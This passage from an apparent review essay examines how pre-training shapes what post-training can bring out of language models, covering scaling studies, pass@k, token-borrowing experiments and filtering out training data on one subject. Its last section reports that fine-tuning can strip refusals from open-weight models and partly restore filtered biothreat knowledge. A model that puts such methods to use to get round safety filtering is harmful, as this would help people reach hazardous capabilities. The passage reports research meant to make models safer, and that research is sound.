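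This experiment has only three data points, and the versions with a lower loss had also seen more code. It is still probably more useful to a company than the academic experiments, because the model is hundreds of times larger than most of the chess models and the tasks are real programming work. Cursor also started from a model that someone else had pre-trained, so it got the benefit of more pre-training data without pre-training a model from scratch.

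Released models show a similar dependence on the base. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered benchmark scores for about 7,000 model checkpoints. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 per cent of post-trained models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from one period held to within 2 per cent for models released in the next, so new post-training methods had not moved this upper limit much. On hard mathematics problems, however, the limit kept rising for the same pre-training compute.

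The scores cannot show why mathematics was different. Developers may have become better at post-training for it or put more mathematics into their newer base models. On a knowledge-heavy exam, base models were already close to the best post-trained scores for their compute, but they were far below those scores on hard mathematics and on following instructions. A company that only does post-training has the most to gain in those two areas.

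Pre-training loss is a good guide when models differ mainly in how long they trained, but it can mislead when they differ in how they trained. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, and then fine-tuned them on a range of tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss of the values they tried, but 0.3 gave the best average result after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

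A company choosing between downloadable models usually cannot find out how the developers chose the training settings, and it cannot change them afterwards. It would learn more from briefly fine-tuning each candidate than from comparing their losses.

### More relevant data or a larger model

The chess models had only one subject to learn, but the developer of a general model must choose between adding data on the subject it cares about and making the whole model larger. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared these options. The starting model had 1 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. On competition-style problems, applying reinforcement learning directly to this base model worked less well than supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

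They then pre-trained two alternatives from scratch. The first had 4 billion parameters and used the same data. It scored higher than the smaller model both before and after reinforcement learning, but its improvement from reinforcement learning was no bigger. The second kept the original size and added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text. It improved much more, and reinforcement learning now matched supervised fine-tuning. Pre-training the larger model took more than three times as much compute as pre-training the one with the extra data, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The added text also made training a fifth longer, so its content may not explain the whole gain.

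The same study gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning needs much preparation. When applied after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, it raised accuracy on primary-school problems from about 2 to 18 per cent. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. However, some runs from the earliest checkpoints did not improve at all, and Bansal and colleagues report the ones that succeeded. The pre-training text was also rich in mathematics, which may be why the model needed so few tokens.

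In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested fairly directly whether the relevant data can come later, which matters a good deal to a company. They trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, from pre-training through reinforcement learning. The pre-training text was general and educational web pages. Some models then had continued pre-training on mathematics, and others went straight to post-training.

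A 1-billion-parameter model trained without the mathematics text solved 6 per cent of a set of primary-school problems after supervised fine-tuning. With 42 billion tokens of mathematics, mixed with 8 billion tokens of the original kind of text to reduce forgetting, it solved 21 per cent. In models trained without the mathematics text, reinforcement learning could lower scores on measures that use several attempts. The gains from reinforcement learning tended to grow with the amount of mathematics text, up to about 32 billion tokens, after which the scores levelled off.

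As in the other studies, the model needed relevant text before reinforcement learning, but Qi and colleagues added that text after general pre-training had ended. They did not compare this with mixing the same text in from the start, which might have worked better. Their result is encouraging for a company that can download a suitable base model, although 42 billion tokens is far more text than most companies own.

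### Whether reasoning data has to come early

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for putting reasoning data into pre-training. The researchers pre-trained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One model had no special reasoning data. For the other three, a fifth of the training mix consisted of questions with worked answers in mathematics, code and science, taken from a small, high-quality dataset for one model, a large, diverse dataset for another, and both for the third. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the high-quality dataset. The table gives average scores. The benchmarks used after fine-tuning were harder, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

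| Reasoning data in pre-training | After pre-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, diverse set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Doubling the fine-tuning data did not close the gap, and the model without early reasoning data still scored below the weakest of the other three. Akter and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on that model and on the one given both datasets early. The model with both datasets averaged 56.7, and the model with neither averaged 37.9. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition for strong school students, they scored 45.2 and 12.3 per cent respectively.

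Akter and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning cannot fully replace early reasoning data. Their results do not quite establish this. The scores of the model without such data would have to level off, but they still rose when its fine-tuning was doubled. The reported gain of 7.4 points seems to use a starting score averaged over several fine-tuning datasets, but on the high-quality data alone the gain was still about four points.

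The amounts of reasoning data were also very unequal. The three models with early reasoning data had 200 billion tokens of it (a fifth of 1 trillion), on top of the fine-tuning that every model received. The fairer test would be to give the fourth model 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in continued pre-training, but the study did not include it. The experiment does show that an ordinary amount of fine-tuning is a poor substitute for a very large amount of pre-training data, which strongly supports the cost claim.

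A smaller result from the same study is relevant to how companies choose a base model. Adding the high-quality set to the diverse one made no difference to scores after pre-training but raised them by more than four points after fine-tuning, so benchmarks of the base model had missed a benefit of the added data. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, derive a comparable effect mathematically. In their analysis, pre-training data balanced across categories leaves a model with latent abilities that post-training can activate. They prove this for a very simplified model that estimates the weights in a linear regression, and they represent reinforcement learning as a penalty on the final answer only. The proof shows that such an effect is possible, but not how large it is in a language model.

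Part 4.2 (2026) of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that includes Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, goes further and recommends introducing simple reasoning examples well before a model has trained on its first trillion tokens. The study was designed mainly to compare architectures. It covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each pre-trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of high-quality web text. An 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000.

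One test asked questions that take two steps to answer. For example, a prompt gives the birth years of Ann, Ben and Carl, states that Dora was born in the same year as Ben, Ed in the same year as Carl and Fay in the same year as Ann, and then asks for Dora's year of birth. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. The 8-billion-parameter models with the standard Transformer architecture were right about half the time, and all the others scored within five percentage points of chance. When 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements, even the best models lost most of their advantage.

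The models could find information in a short prompt. When the prompt stated a person's birth year directly and contained no unrelated text, every model gave the right year at least 99 per cent of the time. But they failed to follow the link from one person to another, which training on a trillion tokens of good web text had barely taught them to do.

These measurements are of base models, without fine-tuning on two-step questions, reinforcement learning or reasoning text added in mid-training, so they cannot show that post-training would have come too late. The argument that post-training often comes too late is from earlier parts of the series. In one, a small model pre-trained only on error-free solutions to mathematics problems had not learned to correct mistakes, and fine-tuning a small set of added parameters did not teach it to. Fine-tuning the whole model worked only when it went on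 for about as long as pre-training. In another, models that could recall facts perfectly were poor at comparing or classifying them unless they first wrote the facts down.

Part 4.2 describes fine-tuning of that length as effectively continued pre-training. This again supports the claim that the skill can be added later, but only with a lot of training. The exception for writing out steps also matters, because current reasoning models do this. A model that first writes "Dora has the same birth year as Ben" has split one two-step question into two easy ones. The study doesn't compare early reasoning examples with late ones, either. The advice to include them early may well be right, but it is based on small models and on a skill that the larger ones lack.

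### When longer pre-training does harm

A developer can pre-train a model for too long, because lower loss does not always lead to better results after post-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a case with OLMo-1B, an early open model from the Allen Institute with about 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving throughout its 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. But after checkpoints were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the final one scored about 2 per cent lower on several standard benchmarks than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens. It was roughly level with the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion, so the second half of pre-training had brought no benefit to the fine-tuned model.

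To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pre-trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise to the parameters, and the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (the size of each adjustment) had a similar effect. Early in pre-training, a model improves faster than it becomes fragile, but later the fragility can grow faster, and more pre-training then makes the fine-tuned model worse.

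Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the common practice of reducing the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. This lowers the loss but also leaves the model "sharper", meaning that a small change to its parameters raises the loss by more. In tests on four models with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning at a low learning rate preserved more of the model's general skills than fine-tuning at a high one, even when both versions had learned the fine-tuning data equally well.

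The harm is real but does not appear in every setting. Springer and colleagues did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they left reinforcement learning to later work. Qi and colleagues included reinforcement learning and found that the benefit of general pre-training levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Beyond that, their 1-billion-parameter models did slightly worse on some tasks outside mathematics. But in chess, Shen and colleagues found that more pre-training kept helping at every model size, over the range of compute they tried. This may be because all of the chess data was relevant to the final task, while the extra web pages in Qi and colleagues' study helped less and less with mathematics.

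Small downloadable models are most at risk, since their developers often train them on thousands of tokens per parameter (about 3,000 for OLMo-1B). If such a model gets worse after fine-tuning, it may still have the knowledge the company needs. Trying a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint costs far less than a new pre-training run.

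## Whether post-training creates abilities or brings out existing ones

Comparing models with different pre-training shows how much a finished model's abilities depend on its base model. Other experiments keep the base model fixed and examine what post-training changes, to test the view that post-training elicits existing abilities.

### What a thousand examples can show

In 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Meta model on only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples and obtained a capable chat assistant. *LIMA*, their paper, proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model which style of answer to give. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to reasoning, again with about 1,000 examples. Yang's later *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026) discusses sample-efficient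 reasoning under the heading "pretraining as the foundation of capability".

LIMA's 1,000 examples seem far too few to teach the ability, which suggests that the model already had it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because of what the early tests measured. In the Interconnects essay defending the elicitation view, Lambert notes that a few thousand examples can greatly change a model's scores on chat benchmarks, but that these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Lambert gives this as the reason Meta would not train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone.

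More examples can still help after a few have produced a large gain. A model fine-tuned on the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset kept improving at mathematics as the number of examples grew to 14.3 million, although most of the gain came early.

The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much information they contain. The examples in s1 included long chains of reasoning written by a stronger Google model, so the training was partly distillation. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that such examples can teach a model behaviour it would rarely or never have produced otherwise.

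Lambert finds the best support for elicitation in reinforcement learning, where practice on a few thousand problems can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions. But the model makes many attempts at each problem during training, so the number of problems understates the amount of training. A more direct test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem and see which ones it can already solve.

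### Many attempts at the same problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 2 per cent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 per cent.

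In practice researchers do not know p. If they estimate it from a limited number of attempts and put the estimate into this formula, the result is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased estimator. The model makes n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and c of them are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

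C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. If one of 512 attempts at a problem is correct, the estimated pass@256 for that problem is 50 per cent, because half of all selections of 256 attempts include the correct one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts, k, grew, and sometimes overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach.

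A model can improve on its first attempt and still solve fewer problems overall. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to polarisation, in which training pushes some problems towards certain success and others towards certain failure. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10 per cent of attempts and another on 2 per cent, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and reduces the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 per cent, while average pass@256 (the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts) falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

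The main objection to this kind of evidence is that a model can score well by luck when k is large. Many of these studies use AIME, a competition for strong American school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a pass@256 of about 23 per cent. Models can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and base models get more chances to do so because their answers usually vary more.

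Studies that check the reasoning as well as the answer, such as Zhang, Neubig and Yue's arithmetic experiments, tend to be more favourable to reinforcement learning. But the arithmetic experiments used small models and very uniform data, so the contrast does not show that luck explains all of Yue and colleagues' result.

### Borrowing 4 per cent of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined which changes in a model's behaviour account for its improvement after reinforcement learning. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter base model, on mathematics problems, without any supervised fine-tuning first. They removed test problems from the training data. The base model and the trained copy each made 16 attempts at each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Average accuracy on a single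 attempt was 10.0 per cent for the base model and 19.3 per cent for the trained copy.

The trained model also consistently began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer compared with 0.3 for the base model, and wrote answers twice as long. To find out which of these differences mattered, Zhang and colleagues changed how the base model generated text without changing its parameters.

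The researchers first tested the simplest version of the elicitation view, that reinforcement learning only makes a model favour answers it already considers likely. If so, sampling the base model's most likely answers more often should produce the same gain. They used a method that aims to choose each answer in proportion to the fourth power of its original probability, so that an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This recovered 18 to 27 per cent of the gain on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, across three pairs of models, but brought no consistent improvement on AIME.

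Inserting some of the trained model's tokens into the base model's output worked far better. At each position, the researchers compared the two models' most likely tokens. Where these matched, the base model sampled its next token as usual. Where they differed, at about 4 per cent of positions, the researchers inserted the trained model's most likely token. The table compares this method with simpler changes.

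| Change to the base model's output | Accuracy, one attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Insert "Wait" at points set by a rule | 4.5% | none |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's own likeliest token where the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's token where the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
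| Replace it with the trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The effect of "Alright" is good evidence for elicitation. The word contains no mathematics, so the improvement must come from abilities the base model already had. The 35 per cent figure is rough, because the base model's accuracy varied from 8.2 to 10.3 per cent between runs, and beginning with "Alright, I" raised it only to 11.6 per cent.

The later tokens are harder to interpret. The base model wrote 96 per cent of the text, which suggests that it had most of what it needed. But the other 4 per cent comes to about 250 tokens in an average answer of 6,200, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Few of them were conspicuous words like "Wait". In successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed on all 16 attempts, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and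 less than 3 per cent were pause or opening words.

The word "Wait" helped only in the right place. In one successful answer, the trained model wrote "Wait" just after a total, which led it to check for double counting. When the researchers inserted the word by rule, it interrupted reasoning that was going well, and accuracy fell by more than half. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model when to check its work, which none of the fixed rules could reproduce. For a company, this suggests that clever prompts and sampling methods can recover some, but not all, of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

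The researchers then ran a larger test with hundreds of attempts per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The first two rows reproduce the pattern Yue and colleagues found, in which the trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts. The base model with borrowed tokens was about as accurate as the trained model on one attempt and beat it by 6.1 points at 256 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model alone is less certain, because the confidence interval for that difference just includes zero. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 showed a similar pattern.

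Mixing whole answers from the two models did not have the same effect. When the researchers took 92 per cent of attempts from the trained model and the rest from the base model, pass@256 was only 61.5 per cent. Borrowing takes more compute, because both models have to run for every token, so these comparisons use equal numbers of attempts but not equal compute.

A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore have learned useful choices even if it solves no more problems than its base at a large k. This weakens Yue and colleagues' inference from the large-k scores. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, it does not show that the training created new lines of reasoning, because 256 attempts cannot reveal everything a base model can produce.

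### Building on abilities the model already has

Several studies report that post-training extended what a model could solve. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning can do this if it runs longer and is carefully controlled.

Wang and colleagues start by calculating how a model's accuracy on each step affects its accuracy on a long problem. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, its chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If it gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. A moderate improvement on easy steps can therefore let a model regularly solve problems it almost never solved before.

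They tested this with four invented symbol systems that the models were unlikely to have seen in pre-training. In one, each state is three letters, and two states are combined by adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only on single operations, with 3,200 examples for each system, then tested them on problems that needed two to five operations.

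Before training, the models had failed some of these problems on all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 per cent of those problems on at least one attempt in eight, and their success rate on the ones they solved averaged about 60 per cent. Requiring one success in eight largely rules out lucky guesses. The models had never practised a multi-step problem, so they had not simply learned to repeat solutions they had occasionally found before.

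Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability, but zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. A five-step problem with a 0.24 per cent success rate would have a pass@128 of 27 per cent and a pass@1,024 of 92 per cent, so the solution could have been found before training with more attempts. Most of the models had already been post-trained, so for them the study measures what further reinforcement learning adds. The Llama and Gemma models often got worse at skills they had mastered as they improved at weak ones.

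Practising smaller steps does not help if the model cannot do the steps either. Common reinforcement learning methods score each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage, the difference between its score and the average, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt at a problem scores 0, every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such problems useful.

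Their method has three steps, which they repeated three times. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find which ones it could barely solve or could not solve. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of solutions from a teacher, covering 10 problems just within its reach and 10 just beyond it. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on a range of problems suited to the model's current level.

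The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Before the curriculum, the models had failed a test problem on all 256 attempts in 538 cases, counting each model separately. Afterward, they could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 others that they had solved before, which left 350 unsolved.

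This is evidence that post-training as a whole can extend a model's abilities, but not that reinforcement learning alone can. The teacher's solutions added outside information, and the main comparison does not include a model that received those solutions without the curriculum.

The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20 per cent of MATH-500 on the first attempt, but Zhang and colleagues measured 76 per cent for the base version of the same model. On AIME 2024, a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason solved none of the problems on its first attempt. The test conditions probably kept the scores below the models' actual ability, and part of the reported gain may come from the models adapting to those conditions.

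In the chess experiments, researchers can calculate how likely a model is to play each legal move, so Shen and colleagues could test whether reinforcement learning had sharpened all of a model's preferences by the same amount. Uniform sharpening explained the changes only moderately well, and the amount of sharpening differed a lot between positions. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three choices.

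On hard puzzles, training also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, while the right one stayed outside the top three. That may be why the larger models' pass@16 barely improved. Whether the promoted moves count as new is debatable, because a move with a probability of 4 per cent is almost certain to appear at least once in 128 attempts. The baseline was also the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not show how likely the move was in the base model.

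### Larger and commercial models

Most of this evidence comes from small models and short training runs, while commercial developers spend far more on reinforcement learning. Cursor reports that its Composer 2 coding model's average score and best-of-K score (the best result among K attempts at a task) both rose throughout reinforcement learning. Both scores rose on held-out tasks and on a benchmark drawn from Cursor engineers' work. Cursor concludes that training improved the model's coverage of correct solutions as well as making it more consistent.

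The result is encouraging because these are long programming tasks, where a lucky guess is much less likely than in a competition with numerical answers. How much it counts against Yue and colleagues' view depends on K, the number of attempts. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the trained model still led its base at 128 attempts, so both views would predict a rise in best-of-K at a smaller K. Cursor had also continued pre-training the model on a large amount of code, so the reinforcement learning that followed may have brought out abilities it learned at that stage.

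OpenAI's models are probably the best-known example of large gains on a single base model. Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis reported that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share the GPT-4o base, and they attribute 18 months of improvement solely to post-training and more reinforcement learning. By January 2026, human judges had rated GPT-5.2's work as equal to or better than an expert's on about 71 per cent of tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of digital work from 44 occupations.

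If the report is right, a developer can improve its models a great deal without a new pre-training run. But this is SemiAnalysis's account, not OpenAI's. Kourabi and Patel also write that OpenAI feeds data from its post-training projects back into mid-training, so the later models may have had substantial new next-token training on top of GPT-4o. Outsiders also can't tell whether the GPT-4o base model already had the abilities, because nobody outside OpenAI can give it thousands of attempts at the problems that o3 solves. A company with a weaker base model or less reinforcement learning data should not expect the same gains.

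The largest gap between base and post-trained models is on a test of language analysis. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) contains 236 open-ended questions collected from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. In one, a speaker promises a lot of backstory and another replies "Drop the lore man". A full answer has to explain that the reply could mean either "tell me" or "leave it out". Experts scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the table gives the average score on 222 of the questions as a percentage of the maximum.

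| Model family | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 2.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.7% | 40.5% |

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same family, scored 49.1 per cent. Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training adds such skills piece by piece. The models were better at logic than at literary style or deliberately misleading questions. Larger open-weight models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

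The scores show that a base model is of little use to someone who simply asks it a question, but they are much weaker evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. A base model continues text, and the researchers gave it each question without worked examples to show what kind of text should follow. Both base models also had shorter output limits than their post-trained versions, and the prompt formats differed. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that these differences limit what can be concluded about training from their comparison.

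They also cite Hu and Levy (2023), who found that language models recognise grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answer direct questions about them. A fairer test would have given the base models several sample questions with expert answers, and many attempts at each new question. Until someone runs that test, LALA's results are about as consistent with post-training bringing out existing abilities as with it creating new ones.

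### What the disagreement is about

Li and Liu try to make the distinction precise by defining a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. They call post-training elicitation if it makes behaviours within that set more reliable, and creation if it changes the set. This applies to both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so knowing which method was used is not enough to tell whether elicitation or creation has happened.

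Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which maximises the score while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. For a given prompt, the best solution is:

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, R(y) is the answer's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Li and Liu call this a free-energy view because physicists use the same form of equation to describe how likely a system is to be in each state, given that state's energy.

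Suppose the starting model gives a particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time and the right one 1 per cent of the time. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by e⁵, or about 148. The right answer goes from 50 times less likely than the wrong one to about three times more likely. Accuracy jumps, but only because the model now favours an answer it could already give. If the right answer's starting probability, p₀, is zero, no score can raise it.

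Li and Liu describe four situations:

- The model already produces the behaviour regularly, and post-training stabilises it.
- The behaviour is rare but appears in repeated sampling, and post-training makes it common.
- The behaviour depends on a chain of unlikely steps, and the model needs help from search, tools or feedback along the way.
- The behaviour is out of reach, and the model needs new data or a different way of learning.

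They count the first two as elicitation. Creation begins with the third, where post-training changes how the model arrives at an answer.

Creating an ability is hard to distinguish from bringing out an existing one because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero. In the strict mathematical sense, nearly everything is already within its reach. Li and Liu accept this, so their definition depends on the base model, the sampling method and the number of attempts allowed. With a success rate of 0.24 per cent on the five-step problem, a model will usually fail in 128 attempts but usually succeed at least once in 1,000. Training that raises the rate to 17 per cent therefore counts as creation if 128 attempts are allowed and as elicitation if 1,000 are, although the change in the model is the same.

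To that extent the disagreement is about words, since Wang and colleagues and Lambert could accept all the same experimental results. Wang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning amplifies single steps and creates the ability to combine them. Lambert would probably say that it strengthens behaviour that was latent in the base model.

Researchers also have a substantive disagreement about how much a model can improve by practising problems within its reach. The formula treats each prompt separately, but real training changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. Practice on one kind of problem can therefore change the model's answers to another kind, as it did when models that had practised single operations began to solve longer problems. If developers can repeat this process many times, the base model determines the starting point of training more than the final result.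 The evidence so far supports a few such steps on mathematics and puzzles, but it does not show how many steps are possible or whether the process works in subjects where answers are hard to check.

The number of attempts allowed also matters commercially. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 can be useful when software can test every attempt, as it often can with code. For legal advice or a medical summary, someone would have to read the 1,000 answers to find the right one. A company in those fields has little use for a latent ability until post-training makes it reliable, whether researchers call that creating the ability or bringing it out.

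A company can run a version of Cai and colleagues' first step before it decides how to train. It would take a sample of its own tasks with known answers, give a downloadable model a few hundred attempts at each, and check the reasoning in the successful attempts. If the model succeeds on even 1 or 2 per cent of attempts, reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce. If it never succeeds, the company can try training it on easier versions of the tasks or on solutions from a stronger model.

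## Leaving data out: what a model never trained on a subject cannot do

If a downloaded model never succeeds at a company's tasks, the cause may be missing training data, but outsiders usually cannot check. Some researchers create such a gap deliberately by pre-training the same model twice, once on a full body of text and once without the text on a particular subject. Since nothing else differs, the missing text must cause any consistent difference between the two models. They can then train the second model on the subject and see how much data it needs to catch up.

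Most of this work aims to make models safer. Users can easily fine-tune away an open-weight model's refusals, so researchers want to know whether it helps if the model never learned about a dangerous subject. The same experiments also indicate how serious a problem it is for a company when its base model lacks a subject the company needs. The results of removing one subject are easier to interpret than those of training a model only on old text, which removes every later development at once.

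### A subject missing from 550 billion tokens

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pre-training and 50 billion of mid-training. They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to hazardous biology from the data for the others. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pre-training documents and 9.36 per cent of the mid-training ones. A weaker filter used a classifier during mid-training to keep harmless documents that the term list would have removed, and it dropped only 4.96 per cent of the mid-training documents. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

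The main test was WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to what someone would need to make a weapon. A model can score 46 per cent on the original questions without knowing the subject, by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

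The researchers found that filtering caused no overall decline on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, although EleutherAI's blog post on *Deep Ignorance* mentions a slight drop in general knowledge with the strong filter. Many of the removed documents had little to do with weapons. A developer can apparently remove almost a tenth of its documents without much damage to the model's abilities outside the filtered subject.

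The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the removed subject, including the papers the test questions were based on. The filtered models improved but remained clearly worse than the unfiltered one. Other models had been trained on the full data and then post-trained to suppress the knowledge. These recovered it after much less fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the suppression, though it did not help the filtered models.

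This is good evidence that an ordinary amount of fine-tuning cannot replace missing pre-training data. But the fine-tuning data was small compared with what the models had missed. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, put the fine-tuning data at 0.055 per cent of the pre-training tokens. If the documents that the strong filter dropped were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, more than 150 times as many as the fine-tuning used.

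In a University of Oxford press release (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His claim goes further than the experiment, which shows that restoring the knowledge is difficult but not that it is impossible. The paper is more careful and acknowledges that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount". EleutherAI calls the filtered models resistant rather than robust because it expects that enough good data would overcome the filtering.

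O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding that data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A company with a large archive in its own field would have much less difficulty finding data.

### How much compute the missing text was worth

The size of the gap depends on how well the filter finds documents about the subject. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pre-training data. The researchers trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one model with filtering and one without. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop on the other tests.

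Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8 points above it:

relative reduction = 1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 = 33%

The 33 per cent reduction that Anthropic reports is therefore a third of a small margin. The filtered model may have kept the rest of that margin because the filter missed some documents, or because ordinary science helps with the questions. The right documents were hard to find. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents gave no reduction when the researchers added it as a second check on real ones.

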